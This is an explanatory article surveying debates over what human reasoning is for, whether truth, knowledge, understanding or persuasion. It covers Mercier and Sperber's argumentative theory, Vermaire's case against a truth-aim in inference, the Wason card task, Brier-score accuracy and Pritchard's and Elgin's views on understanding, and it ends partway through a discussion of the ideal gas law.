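# What Human Reasoning Is For: Truth, Understanding or Persuasion

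## What it means to ask what reasoning is for

Reasoning, in the ordinary sense, is thinking from reasons to a conclusion. People do it when they check a restaurant bill, choose between two routes home or argue about whose turn it is to cook. Philosophers have written about reasoning since antiquity, and psychologists have run experiments on it for more than half a century, but they do not agree on its purpose. Many philosophers hold that people reason to form true beliefs. Others say the aim is knowledge or understanding. Some cognitive scientists think reasoning evolved because it let people persuade one another and judge the arguments they heard.

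According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Western writers before the modern era largely treated reasoning and argument between people as the same thing, and Aristotle defined a deduction as a kind of discourse. A later tradition, following Descartes, treated reasoning as a private act in which one person weighs reasons and decides whether to accept a conclusion. Psychologists mostly adopted this view and tested people alone with puzzles. From the 1960s onwards, they found that people failed simple logical tasks, misjudged probabilities and made biased decisions. These failures need explaining if reasoning exists to lead the individual to the truth, but some of them may not be failures if it exists for another purpose.

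### Inference, reasoning and inquiry

Part of the dispute arises because writers use the word "reasoning" for different things. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber distinguish reasoning from inference. They define inference as any process that produces a new mental representation, such as a belief, an expectation or a plan, from earlier ones. It need not be conscious, and it occurs in vision and the control of movement as well as in thought. Reasoning is inference in which the thinker consciously reaches a conclusion with the supporting premises in mind. Mercier and Sperber see no evidence of it in other animals or in children who cannot yet speak.

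An example from the philosopher Vermaire (2024), in *Judgment's aimless heart*, shows the difference. He asks his friend Winifred whether she will be able to pick up some gin for a dinner party. She stops to think, recalls that it is Sunday and that the local shops sell no liquor on Sundays, and concludes that she can't buy gin today. This is reasoning, since she is aware of the grounds for her conclusion and could state them. But Winifred also inferred, probably without ever noticing, that a question about what she would be able to do was a request. Hardly anyone makes this inference by setting out premises.

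Inquiry is wider than reasoning because it covers everything a person does to settle a question. It includes Winifred's trying to remember the shops' hours and double-checking that today is Sunday, and it would have included telephoning a shop. An inquiry can last for years, and part of it can go well without producing an answer. Buckareff (2023), in *The Constitutive Aim of Inquiry*, describes a historian who wants to know how far one man was responsible for the bomb that exploded in Chicago's Haymarket Square in 1886. She spends a day in the archives finding out where the police stood. The day is a success if she finds good documents, even though the question about the bomb stays open.

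Not everyone uses these words this way. Many psychologists use "reasoning" as a synonym for inference. Vermaire uses "inference" more narrowly than Mercier and Sperber do, only for the last step of conscious reasoning, when Winifred goes from having no opinion to having one. An argument is a set of premises with a conclusion, whereas an inference is an event in a mind. Mercier and Sperber, following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, warn that the steps by which someone arrives at a belief need not match the steps of any argument for it, so a person can offer a good argument for a belief she reached in some other way.

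### Four questions in one

The question "What is reasoning for?" can be about the function of the ability, the aim of the person using it, the standard that separates good reasoning from bad, or the value of what reasoning produces. The claim that belief "aims at truth" is ambiguous in the same way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, philosophers who make this claim have taken the aim to be an intention of the believer, a function of the believer's cognitive system, a norm or a value.

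Mercier and Sperber mean function in the biological sense: an effect of a trait that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. Noses hold up spectacles, but nobody has a nose for that reason, so holding up spectacles is a lucky use and not a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists this contrast among the things that most philosophers want an account of function to capture. Another is malfunction. A heart with a hole in it may pump too little blood to keep its owner alive, and on accounts that look to past natural selection, pumping is still its function. Nobody's intentions come into it. (Some philosophers of biology leave evolutionary history out and identify a part's function with what it contributes to the workings of the whole, but the dispute about reasoning is mostly about history.)

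A trait can have several functions. Mercier and Sperber give the example of human feet, which people use for both running and walking. Both uses may have helped feet to evolve, but humans stand with the whole sole on the ground, including the heel. This posture suits walking better than running, which is strong evidence that walking is the main function. Their claim about reasoning has the same form. They accept that solitary thought may have benefits, and that these may have played some part in the evolution of reasoning. But they argue that the way reasoning works, including its faults, fits the exchange of arguments better than any other function. Prehistoric conversations left no direct evidence, so they rely on what they call "signature effects", features of present-day reasoning that one would expect if it had evolved for argument and that would otherwise be puzzling. This evidence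 is harder to interpret than the anatomy of a foot, because we can watch people walk and run but cannot compare the human mind with one built for solitary discovery.

An aim belongs to a person and depends on how that person sees things. Vermaire imagines someone who raises a hand at an auction to place a bid. Raising the hand also burns calories, disturbs the air and might catch the eye of a long-lost twin. None of these effects is the bidder's aim, because the bidder does not raise the hand to bring them about. Placing a bid is the aim even if the auction accepts only written bids.

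A standard can apply whether or not anyone is trying to meet it. Someone who believes that snow is black has made a mistake, whatever they wanted, while someone who only imagines it has not. Many philosophers explain this by saying that belief has a constitutive aim, which is an aim that something must have to be the kind of thing it is and that sets the standard for its success. Hiding a parcel, for example, requires the goal that somebody not find it. A person with that goal can hide the parcel badly, but a person without it is only putting the parcel down somewhere.

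The value of truth is also distinct from the aim of thinking. True beliefs help people get what they want and keep out of danger, and some philosophers think them good in themselves, but it does not follow that every thinker is after truth. Pritchard (2024), in *Understanding and veritism*, shows how far value and aim can differ. He defends veritism, the view that truth is the fundamental good in matters of belief and that knowledge and understanding owe their epistemic value to it. He also accepts that an inquirer should not stop at a true answer. If a recognised expert gives someone the correct answer to a question and it makes no sense to the hearer, Pritchard thinks the hearer should go on inquiring until it does. He argues that the two views are compatible because caring about the truth properly involves wanting to understand.

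### Why a function does not settle an aim

The reason an ability evolved doesn't determine what a person wants when using it. The evolution of the human foot explains why a woman can walk to the bakery, but not whether she wants bread. Similarly, reasoning could have evolved because it helped people win arguments, and a juror could still use it out of a sincere wish to know whether the defendant did it.

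Vermaire allows that natural selection may give judgments aims of the kind found in a gallbladder, which releases bile to aid digestion, or a houseplant, which turns towards the window to catch the light, though neither has any idea what it is doing. He sets these aims aside because they are not the reasoner's own, and he has other grounds for denying that reasoners aim at truth when they draw an inference. Mercier and Sperber, replying to critics, rejected the idea that they had left truth out. On their account, a speaker argues to persuade and a listener weighs the argument to be well informed, and arguing would make no evolutionary sense if listeners could not tell good arguments from bad.

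The separation is not complete, because some philosophers define the aim of belief in terms of function, and a discovery about function would matter directly to them. Bird (2019), in *The aim of belief and the aim of science*, equates the aim of belief with whatever properly functioning cognitive systems produce, which he takes to be knowledge. His view need not conflict with that of Mercier and Sperber. They hold that the function of inference in general is to add to and correct what a creature knows about its world, and they attribute the argumentative function only to the special kind of inference they call reasoning.

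Facts about how people reason can also count for or against a claim about their aims. If people thinking alone mostly gather support for what they already believe, anyone who says they are after the truth has to explain why they pursue it so badly. Mercier and Sperber themselves sometimes move from claims about why reasoning evolved to claims about what people aim at. They write that the goal of participants in one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty who criticized studies they disliked, was "argumentative rather than epistemic". That is a claim about what those people were trying to do, and a theory of how the ability to reason evolved cannot establish it on its own.

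### Truth, knowledge, understanding and persuasion

The main answers differ in the activity they describe and in the purpose they give it. In 1973 Bernard Williams wrote that belief aims at truth, which became the slogan of the truth answer. David Velleman and Ernest Sosa turned this into a claim about what a person is trying to do in believing or judging, and Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way extended it to reasoning. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Keith Stanovich hold the related view that the main function of deliberate reasoning is to improve the individual's own thinking.

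Bird argues that belief and science both aim at knowledge. Many philosophers similarly think that the point of inquiring into a question is to come to know the answer. Beddor (2024) reports in *Inquiry beyond knowledge* that this view is common, but he argues against it because it fits badly with the attractive idea that people can know things without being absolutely certain of them. He proposes instead that inquirers try to make their degrees of confidence as good as possible.

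Buckareff accepts that forming a belief aims at truth, but argues that the constitutive aim of inquiry is understanding, which means grasping how or why things fit together.

Mercier and Sperber are the best-known defenders of the answer that people often shorten to "persuasion". That word covers only half of the function they propose for reasoning, which is both to produce arguments and to evaluate other people's.

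### The Wason card task

Both sides in the debate over what reasoning is for appeal to a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. The experimenter states a rule: if one side of a card shows a vowel, the other side shows an even number. The participant has to say which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

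Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other would break the rule. Solving the puzzle means asking, for each card, whether its hidden side could make it break the rule.

- E is a vowel. An odd number on the back would break the rule, so the participant must turn it over.
- K is a consonant. The rule covers only vowels, so any number may be on the back.
- 4 is even. A vowel on the back would fit the rule, and so would a consonant, because the rule does not reserve even numbers for vowels. Turning this card over can never show that the rule is false.
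- 7 is odd. A vowel on the back would break the rule, so the participant must turn it over.

The correct choice is E and 7, but most people choose E alone or E and 4. Mercier and Sperber put the success rate for people working alone at around 10 per cent.

That is a round figure. In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) pooled 228 experiments, 104 of which used abstract rules like the one about vowels. In those 104, the correct pair, E and 7, made up 19 per cent of responses that fell among the four selections researchers usually report: E; E and 4; E, 4 and 7; and E and 7. Participants also make other choices, such as the 4 alone, so the share of all participants who succeed is lower. In one experiment with 351 people, 92 picked only the card matching the "if" part of the rule, 99 picked the two cards that the rule mentions, and 20 picked the correct pair.

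People still choose E and 4 when the experimenter adds a "not" to the rule, so that a card with a vowel must not have an even number on its other side. Their choice is now correct, because a vowel with an even number would break the new rule. They seem simply to pick the cards that the rule brings to mind, without trying to confirm or refute it.

People do much better with rules about what someone may or may not do. In one version, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, each card stands for a drinker, and the participant looks for possible offenders. The correct choices are the beer drinker and the person under age, which is the same pattern as E and 7. Across 80 experiments of this type, Ragni and colleagues found that the correct pair made up 64 per cent of the four usual selections. The two tasks are not fully comparable, because looking for people who break a rule differs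 from testing whether a rule is true. But the result does show that most people can pick out the relevant cards when they have a reason to look for a violation. Mercier and Sperber think that participants working alone on the letters and numbers lack such a reason because they have nobody to argue with, and point out that groups who discuss the puzzle do far better.

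## The view that reasoning aims at truth

People who choose E and 4 in Wason's puzzle have reasoned badly. Many philosophers would explain the mistake by saying that the participants wanted to believe the truth about the rule, and turning over the 4 could not help them do so. This explanation assumes that people aim at truth when they reason.

Bernard Williams's slogan that belief aims at truth left open who has the aim, since a belief is a state of mind and can't try to do anything. David Velleman attributed the aim to the believer, writing in 2000 that to believe something is "to regard it as true with the aim of thereby accepting a truth" (quoted in Vermaire). The aim has to be part of the definition because people also regard things as true when they imagine or assume them. A detective who assumes for the sake of argument that the butler did it is not trying to accept a truth by assuming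 it, and so does not yet believe it.

In 2005 Velleman and Nishi Shah applied the idea to judgment, the mental act of settling on an answer to a question. In *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment*, McGrath (2022) rejects their view but gives an example that shows its appeal. Someone tells himself that something wasn't his fault, though he knows it was, to feel better. He affirms it without judging it to be true, and the natural explanation is that he affirms it with the wrong aim.

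Horst argues in *How Reasoning Aims at Truth* that truth is the aim of reasoning, and that beliefs share this aim only to the extent that people control them by reasoning. This is a weaker claim than that all beliefs aim at truth, because a belief that comes from wishful thinking need not aim at anything.

### What a truth-aim would explain

Vermaire suggests that philosophers accept the idea that belief aims at truth more for what it would explain than because they notice such an aim in themselves. It might explain, for example, why people cannot believe at will. A woman offered a thousand pounds to believe that the number of stars is even can say that it is, or bet on it, but she can't simply decide to believe it. According to Velleman, believing at will would mean believing something whether or not it was true, but a state of mind is a belief only if it aims at truth.

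The aim of reaching the truth might also explain why a false belief is a mistake, since the believer would have failed at what she was trying to do, like an archer who misses the target.

On the view that reasoning aims at truth, the rules of evidence are advice about how to reach true beliefs. Dark clouds make rain likely, so someone who sees them and believes that it will rain is probably right. Anyone who wants true beliefs therefore has a reason to follow the evidence, just as anyone who wants bread has a reason to go to the bakery.

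Horst adds that having an aim would distinguish reasoning from the mere association of thoughts. A man may think of the sea whenever he thinks of his grandmother, but he doesn't conclude anything about the sea from thinking of her.

### How a reasoner could have the aim

The obvious explanation of how reasoning aims at truth is that reasoners intend to believe the truth. An intention to reach a shop guides a person across the street, and perhaps a similar intention guides her from one belief to the next. Horst objects that this explanation is circular. To carry out an intention to believe the truth, she must work out what it requires of her now, for example whether to believe that the shop is open. To work that out, she has to ask whether her evidence shows that the shop is open, which is itself reasoning aimed at truth. If an intention has to guide this reasoning too, carrying out that intention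 requires further reasoning, and so on without end.

McHugh and Way (2017), in *What is Reasoning?*, avoid the regress by not appealing to an intention. They argue that the purpose of reasoning determines what counts as good reasoning, just as a good knife is one that cuts well because knives are for cutting. The purpose of reasoning, in their view, is to get "fitting" attitudes, meaning attitudes that are right for their objects. Fear fits a charging tiger but not a kitten. An intention is fitting if the action is worth choosing, and a belief is fitting if it is true. This aim therefore covers reasoning about what to do, and in reasoning about what to believe it amounts to truth.

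Convention makes checkmate the point of chess, so people can play without trying to win. No convention fixes the point of reasoning, so McHugh and Way conclude that reasoners must themselves aim at truth, as people building a house aim to build one. They can have this aim without thinking about it, as long as they are sensitive to whether their steps lead from true beliefs to true beliefs. This sensitivity shows when a habit of thought goes wrong. Someone who normally believes what people tell her stops when she learns that the speaker is a liar. Someone who accepts "if P, then Q" along with P, but finds Q wildly improbable, may give up one of those beliefs instead of accepting Q. Someone may also reason that if Jane had a beer, there are none left, and there are none left, so Jane had a beer. A person who sees that somebody else may have drunk the last one will stop arguing this way. McHugh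 and Way think that habits of reasoning, together with the tendency to correct them, amount to an aim. Bad reasoning still counts as reasoning on their account, because people can pursue an aim badly.

Horst objects that a disposition, however reliable, is not an aim. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water, but it does not aim to. The philosopher John Broome has suggested that reasoners, unlike sugar, can check and correct what they do. Horst doubts that this helps. A person who checks a belief, rather than just feeling an impulse to change it, is guided by whether the belief is true, and being guided by truth is what the account was supposed to explain.

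Broome defines reasoning as following rules for getting from some conscious attitudes to others. McHugh and Way reply that some rules have nothing to do with reasoning. One of Broome's examples is a rule for moving from "It is raining" and "If it is raining, the snow will melt" to "I hear trumpets". A person could follow it while knowing that the weather has no bearing on trumpets, and McHugh and Way think that such a person need not be reasoning. They accept that reasoning involves rules but hold that it also needs an aim. Horst argues that rules cannot explain the aim either, because the problem with the sugar example returns if following a rule means having a disposition to conform to it, and the regress returns if it means intending to conform to it.

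Hlobil (2018), in *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough*, raises a different problem for McHugh and Way. Nobody could consciously think, "The street is wet, so it has rained; but the wet street does not support the conclusion that it has rained," without noticing that something is wrong. A gambler who expects red after a long run of black is also irrational, but he can be fully aware of his thoughts and feel no conflict. Hlobil calls the thought about the street absurd and asks why it is.

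According to the philosopher Paul Boghossian, drawing a conclusion requires taking one's premises to support it. If so, the person looking at the street contradicts herself. McHugh and Way do not accept this requirement, at least in any strong form. They say instead that she is knowingly using a poor means to her aim of believing the truth.

Hlobil answers with a case from vision. People who wear inverting glasses at first see the world upside down, but after several days their vision adjusts. So people have a disposition to see accurately and a further disposition that corrects it, which is the structure McHugh and Way call an aim. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A viewer can see one line as longer and believe that it isn't, and her state of mind is not absurd. A self-correcting disposition therefore cannot explain why the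 thought about the street is absurd. Hlobil suspects that the explanation seems to work only because readers imagine the reasoner thinking of her inference as a way to reach the truth, which McHugh and Way say she need not do.

Horst himself proposes that reasoning exercises a special kind of power. He holds that a person aims at a goal in doing something if the goal both sets the standard for success and explains why she does it. When someone flies to Nepal to climb Everest, the goal of climbing Everest does both. Sugar's solubility meets only the first condition. Sugar can dissolve completely or incompletely, but its solubility does not explain why somebody put it in water. By contrast, Horst argues, an earlier belief prompts a new one in reasoning, and people hold beliefs and reason from them by the same power. Nobody could believe that tomatoes are red and be completely unable to conclude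 that they are coloured. Horst calls this power "self-actualizing" because nothing outside it has to set it off, so it fully explains its own exercise. Its standard of success is truth, so people who exercise it aim at truth without needing an intention to do so.

Vermaire is not persuaded. If someone sees a chipmunk and concludes that there is a mammal in front of her, the chipmunk is part of the explanation. Ordinary aims do not explain themselves completely either. The intention to climb Everest explains the flight to Nepal, but something else has to explain the intention. If an aim had to explain an action fully, the climber would have no aim, but if a partial explanation is enough, Horst has not shown why sugar has no aim.

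### Vermaire's case against a truth-aim in inference

Vermaire's argument appeared in the journal *Noûs*, online in 2024 and in print in 2025. It concerns only inference in his narrow sense, the last step of conscious reasoning. He chose this step because it is where a truth-aim seems most plausible. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

- If someone rationally does one thing in order to achieve another, she does it because she takes the one to be a means to the other.
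- When someone infers a conclusion, she does not do so because she takes believing that conclusion to be a means to believing the truth.
- So when someone infers a conclusion, she does not rationally aim, in inferring it, at believing the truth.

He calls the first premise the doxastic constraint ("doxastic" means "to do with belief") and the second the means-end gap.

The doxastic constraint does not require the person to be conscious of the means-end thought or to believe it fully. An American football player who throws a desperate long pass in the last seconds is trying to win, even if he thinks only that the pass might work. Vermaire also finds support for the constraint in unclear cases. When a driver buckles her seat belt out of habit, it is hard to say whether she is trying to avoid injury, and just as hard to say whether any thought of injury moves her.

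McHugh and Way reject the constraint, as does Horst. One of Hlobil's examples may seem to support them, but Hlobil points out that it differs from inference. When a person raises her arm, her aim guides the contraction of certain muscles, though she may have no idea which ones, and perhaps truth guides inference in the same way. The difference is that she can have mistaken beliefs about her muscles and still raise her arm without any sense of conflict, whereas nobody can calmly draw a conclusion that she thinks her reasons don't support.

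Vermaire adds that such a thin aim would not explain what philosophers wanted it to explain. A disposition to believe what is true often fails, so it does not explain why people cannot believe something for money. Nor does a disposition set a standard by itself. People tend to become drowsy when they inhale chloroform, but someone who stays awake has not made a mistake. The constraint may not hold for everything that could be called an aim, but it is much harder to deny for the kind of aim that would explain why false beliefs are mistakes and why evidence matters.

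For the means-end gap, Vermaire returns to Winifred and the gin. Winifred's premises were about the day of the week and the local shops, not her beliefs. Vermaire argues that the thought "believing that I can't buy gin is a way to believe the truth" could not have led Winifred to the conclusion. To think that this belief would be true, she must already think that she can't buy gin.

Winifred had no view about the gin when she started, so she must have formed this thought while reasoning, even if, as a defender might say, it stayed in the background. If she aimed at truth in forming it, the doxastic constraint requires another thought, about the truth of the background thought, and the same question arises about that one. At some point she must have taken a step without any such thought to guide her.

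A more promising reply is that Winifred trusts a general rule. She may have believed for years that whatever follows from true premises is true, and she could believe this without any opinion about gin. Vermaire answers that she still has to apply the rule. A traveller following signs to York has to read each one, and she turns left because she thinks the left-hand road goes there. Winifred would likewise have to think that this particular conclusion is the true one, which brings back the original difficulty. Replacing that belief with a vague impression or a hunch doesn't help, because she would have to form that without aiming at truth too.

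The defender can still make the weaker claim that some earlier step had no aim but the final one did. Vermaire allows that this is possible but thinks it doesn't help the defender. Winifred could not have taken the earlier step at will. It would have been a mistake if the resulting thought was false, and evidence would have made it rational. A truth-aim was meant to explain these same facts, yet they hold for a step that has no aim. This part of his case is the hardest to answer because it does not depend on showing that every final inference lacks an aim.

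McGrath reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. A person who hears a forecast of rain can judge that it will rain directly on the strength of the forecast. If people judged in order to affirm the truth, the forecast could lead her to that judgment only indirectly, through the thought that affirming "it will rain" would be affirming the truth. McGrath's objection counts against treating judgment as any act done with an aim, whereas Vermaire's problem arises only for truth and goals that depend on it, such as knowledge. For example, if a billionaire offered money to anyone who believed in an afterlife, a sceptic could see that belief as a means to wealth without holding it, but she could not see it as a means to the truth unless she already thought there was an afterlife.

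Vermaire accepts that people pursue the truth. A pupil solving an equation may cross-multiply because she thinks this is a good way to get the right answer, even before she has any idea what it is. A reporter can meet a source to find out how much the governor knew. On Vermaire's account, choosing a question, searching one's memory and checking the result can all aim at truth, and only the moment of concluding cannot. The philosopher David Thorstad denies that inquiry has a constitutive aim, according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* on his work. Vermaire needs only the weaker claim that people who inquire often want the truth.

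If Vermaire is right, something other than the reasoner's aims must explain why false beliefs are mistakes and why evidence makes beliefs rational. He suggests, so far only in outline, that a reasoner is asking how things are, not choosing the beliefs she would like to have. Evidence bears directly on that question, whatever she wants.

Other philosophers have been moving toward similar views. Chrisman and Hubbs (2025), in *Epistemic normativity as autotelic*, reject the comparison between judgment and archery that Ernest Sosa made popular. A critic can judge a chess move by whether it brings checkmate closer, which is a goal beyond the move itself. Chrisman and Hubbs deny that the standards for judgment are of this kind. Worsnip, in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, argues that what people ought to believe, about climate change for instance, does not depend on their goals.

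Steglich-Petersen, in *An Instrumentalist Unification of Zetetic and Epistemic Reasons*, takes the opposite side and tries to explain both reasons to inquire ("zetetic" reasons) and reasons to believe in terms of means and ends. He must address a tension between them that Jane Friedman pointed out in 2020. Suppose Winifred is trying to remember the shops' hours. She also has good evidence for hundreds of other beliefs, such as what colour the walls are. The rules of evidence permit her to form them all, but if she did, she would never answer her question.

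### Aiming at truth in degrees of belief

Someone who is 70 per cent confident of rain has a degree of belief, or credence, of 0.7. A credence is neither true nor false, so aiming at truth must here mean having high credence in what is true and low credence in what is false. Philosophers call this accuracy. Vermaire cites a 1998 paper in which James M. Joyce wrote that rational people must strive for accurate beliefs, and argued from this that credences must obey the laws of probability.

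The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a measure of inaccuracy in 1950. A forecaster states her confidence q that it will rain. Her penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it does not. If she says 0.9, her penalty is 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry.

Suppose that her actual credence in rain is p. By her own lights she has a chance p of paying (1 − q)² and a chance 1 − p of paying q², so the penalty she expects is

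p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying out the brackets gives p − 2pq + pq² + q² − pq². The two terms in pq² cancel and leave p − 2pq + q². Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only (q − p)² depends on what she says. A square is never negative, and this one is zero exactly when q = p. So she expects the smallest penalty, p(1 − p), if she states her actual confidence.

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p = 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected squared-error penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 0.9, the expected penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. It is also 0.25 if she hedges at 0.5, and 0.30 if she claims certainty.

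The squares are essential. If the penalty were the unsquared distance from the truth, 1 − q if it rains and q if it stays dry, her expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This falls as q rises, so she would do best to claim certainty of rain, which has an expected penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for honesty. Theorists call a measure "strictly proper" if everyone expects to do best with the credences they actually have.

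Vermaire limits his argument to full belief, but the calculation has a similar gap. It starts from p, the credence the forecaster already holds. Someone else whose credence is 0.4 will find that 0.4 is best, so the result cannot have led either person to their credence. It can still guide their next choices, such as whether to look at another weather map.

### When an inquirer has done enough

Beddor treats accuracy as an aim of inquiry. He argues against the common view that a detective such as Hercule Poirot may close a case once he knows who did it. His counterexample is a student, Tess, who knows that the Western Roman Empire fell in 476 but is not quite certain. Just before a test, her teacher announces that the date will come up and gives the class five minutes with their books. If inquiry aims at knowledge, Tess has already reached the goal, but it still seems sensible for her to look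 up the date. When Beddor put a version of the story to 100 people online, 90 per cent said that she should check. Some of them may have been thinking of her mark, so the survey is weak evidence about the aim of inquiry.

Beddor also gives an argument that does not rely on the story. He puts Tess's credence at 0.96. On Brier's measure, she expects a penalty of 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0384 if she leaves the book shut. If she trusts the book completely, she will be certain of the date after reading it, whichever date it gives, so her expected penalty is zero. Graham Oddie proved a general result of this kind in 1997. If the measure of value is strictly proper and gathering evidence has no drawbacks of its own, a person who updates her credences by the rules of probability never expects to do worse by gathering it, and she expects to do better if it might change her credence. So even before she knows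 what date the book gives, Tess can see that she has a reason to open it. Vermaire's argument does not apply to an aim of this sort.

Defenders of knowledge as the aim could insist that knowing requires certainty, so Tess did not know the date. Beddor replies that a teacher who watched her write "476" could naturally say she knew the answer while having no idea whether she was certain of it. Their better reply is that knowledge is good enough and anything more is optional. Beddor responds by imagining a reader, Eva, who must choose between two books that are equally quick and pleasant to read. One will give her knowledge of the answers she wants, and the other will give her the same answers with complete certainty. It would be odd to call the two choices equally good.

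Beddor allows that accuracy may not be all that matters. Poirot might be certain that the butler did it because the gardener said so, and be right, although the gardener could easily have been the murderer and lied. A DNA test could not raise Poirot's confidence, but it would give that confidence a more reliable basis. Beddor allows that this could make the confidence more valuable.

Critics may complain that Beddor has set a goal nobody can reach. Chrisman's *The Aim of Belief and the Goal of Truth* quotes a similar, older objection that truth is not a goal in the ordinary sense because we could never realise that we had reached it. Beddor answers that people often say they are absolutely certain of ordinary facts, and he sees no more reason to dismiss all these claims than to dismiss everyday claims to knowledge. Even if the critics are right, Tess needs only to see that reading the page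 is likely to bring her closer to the goal.

Oddie's theorem gives Tess a reason to check the date, but also a reason to read about the Second Punic War. Beddor says her choice should depend partly on how much progress she can expect on each question. Accuracy alone does not make one question more worth answering than another, which is why critics of veritism bring up trivial truths.

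## The view that reasoning aims at understanding

The philosopher Catherine Elgin points out that true beliefs are easy to collect. A person can keep adding two to a number indefinitely, and each sum gives another truth with almost no risk of error. Or they can start from a fact about the world, such as "Cats don't grow on trees", and attach "or it is raining in Peru", then something else, since adding an "or" to a true statement never makes it false. If thinking well means believing as many truths as possible while avoiding falsehoods, collecting truths this way is better than doing a careful experiment, which may take months and produce one result. Pritchard, in *Veritism and the Goal of Inquiry*, quotes the example from Elgin's *True Enough* (2017) and agrees that this conclusion would be crazy.

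Several philosophers think that inquirers aim at understanding, or ought to, because an experiment, unlike a list of sums, can help people understand something. Most of them write about inquiry as a whole, so their arguments may or may not apply to reasoning.

### Knowing the cause without seeing how it works

Pritchard (2016), in *Seeing It for Oneself*, imagines a woman who is curious about the tides. An expert tells her that the moon's gravity causes them, and that their strength varies over the year because the moon's distance from the earth varies. She has a rough idea of gravity as the thing that keeps people on the ground. She believes the expert, who is reliable, so she knows why there are tides. But she may still be baffled by how the moon's gravity could have this effect on the sea.

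She might wonder, for instance, why most coasts have two high tides a day when there is only one moon. Gravity weakens with distance, so the moon pulls the water on the near side of the earth more strongly than it pulls the earth's centre, and the centre more strongly than the water on the far side. This difference stretches the oceans into two bulges, one facing the moon and one facing away, and the turning earth carries each coast through both. Someone who grasps this can also work out that the tides would be higher if the moon were nearer. The woman who has only the expert's sentence can name the cause but cannot answer such questions.

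Pritchard thinks her curiosity ought not to be satisfied yet. He compares understanding to seeing something for oneself. If a physicist could watch the experiment that discovers the Higgs boson and would lose nothing by doing so, but preferred to hear about it from colleagues, we would think she lacked something as an inquirer.

The woman wants to understand why something is so. People can also understand a whole subject, such as physics or the American presidency. Philosophers call this objectual understanding. It comes in degrees and allows for some mistakes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, it would be far too strict to say that an expert with one false belief about a minor point did not understand the field. Elgin thinks understanding why a particular thing happened depends on understanding the subject it belongs to. Pritchard thinks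 people come to understand a subject by fitting many particular explanations together.

### Whether understanding is an achievement

Philosophers have long asked why knowledge is better than a true belief that someone reached by luck. If good evidence matters only because it tends to lead to truth, it seems to add nothing once a belief is true. Jonathan Kvanvig pressed this difficulty in a 2003 book and argued that understanding has the special value that people wrongly attribute to knowledge. A student who memorises a textbook can know a great deal while understanding little, and most people would rather understand.

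Pritchard tried to explain this value by arguing that understanding why something is so is always an achievement. He defines an achievement as a success that someone owes to their own ability and that involves either overcoming a significant obstacle or using significant ability, so picking up a mug of tea does not count. He thinks achievements are valuable for their own sake. He argues that if people could choose between merely succeeding and succeeding through their own ability, with no practical difference, they would rightly prefer the second.

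Knowledge does not always involve an achievement. If a parent tells a small child that faulty wiring burned the house down, the child knows why it burned down, but most of the credit belongs to the parent. The child also does not understand why it did, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard takes this as evidence that understanding and achievement go together.

Pritchard also draws evidence from a case in which a homeowner asks a fire officer why his house burned down and gets the right answer. The homeowner doesn't realise that everyone else nearby in a fire officer's uniform is an impostor who would have lied. Pritchard thinks this luck prevents the homeowner from knowing the cause but not from understanding it. Similarly, an archer's skilful shot is still an achievement even if he happened to aim at the only target on the range without an invisible force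 field around it.

Critics reply that people often understand things without difficulty. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, imagine a woman called Lauren who might try to work out why M-theory, a theory in physics, requires eleven dimensions, or why her tumble-dryer has stopped (somebody unplugged it). She can come to understand both, but only the first takes much ability or effort. Whiting (2012), in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, describes a gardener who notices slugs on his failing lettuces and works out what is wrong, and a father who sees his son knock over a glass and understands at once why there is milk on the floor.

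Whiting also imagines that his son comes in from the garden and tells him that slugs are eating the lettuces. Whiting now understands why the lettuces are failing, though the credit belongs to his son. His son's word is enough, while the expert's word about the tides was not, because of what the listener already knows in each case. Anyone who knows what slugs do to leaves can see how they would ruin a lettuce, but someone with only a rough idea of gravity can't see how the moon could raise the sea.

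Pritchard could insist that these people don't really understand, but Carter and Gordon point out that he would then have to deny much of the understanding that people ordinarily claim. Their objection seems right. They propose that the special value belongs to a rich understanding of a wide subject. A novice fire officer who spots faulty wiring understands why a house burned down, and so does a chemist who has studied such reactions for years. But the chemist can also say what would have happened under other conditions and see how new findings fit with the rest, which the novice mostly can't.

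Whiting has a more general objection, which would apply even if understanding were always hard to reach. Whether something is an achievement depends on how it came about, so the value of achievement belongs to coming to understand something, not to continuing to understand it. Climbing Everest is a great achievement, but sitting on the summit is not, even if climbing is the only way to get there. Whiting admits that this objection is not decisive, but people want to go on understanding things long after they have worked them out, and Pritchard's argument does not explain why. Carter and Gordon avoid this problem by attributing the value to the understanding itself. Their main support is that people enjoy such understanding and admire it in others, which does not explain why it is valuable.

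### Understanding through statements known to be false

Elgin makes a more radical claim. She argues that understanding can rest partly on statements that the people who use them know to be false, and that truth therefore cannot be the goal of science. One of her favourite examples is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature above absolute zero, and R a constant. In a sealed container V and n stay the same, so doubling T doubles P.

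The pressure of a gas comes from molecules hitting the walls of its container. A molecule moving twice as fast hits the wall twice as hard and twice as often, so it contributes four times the pressure. The temperature of the gas also rises with the square of the molecules' speed, so temperature and pressure go up together.

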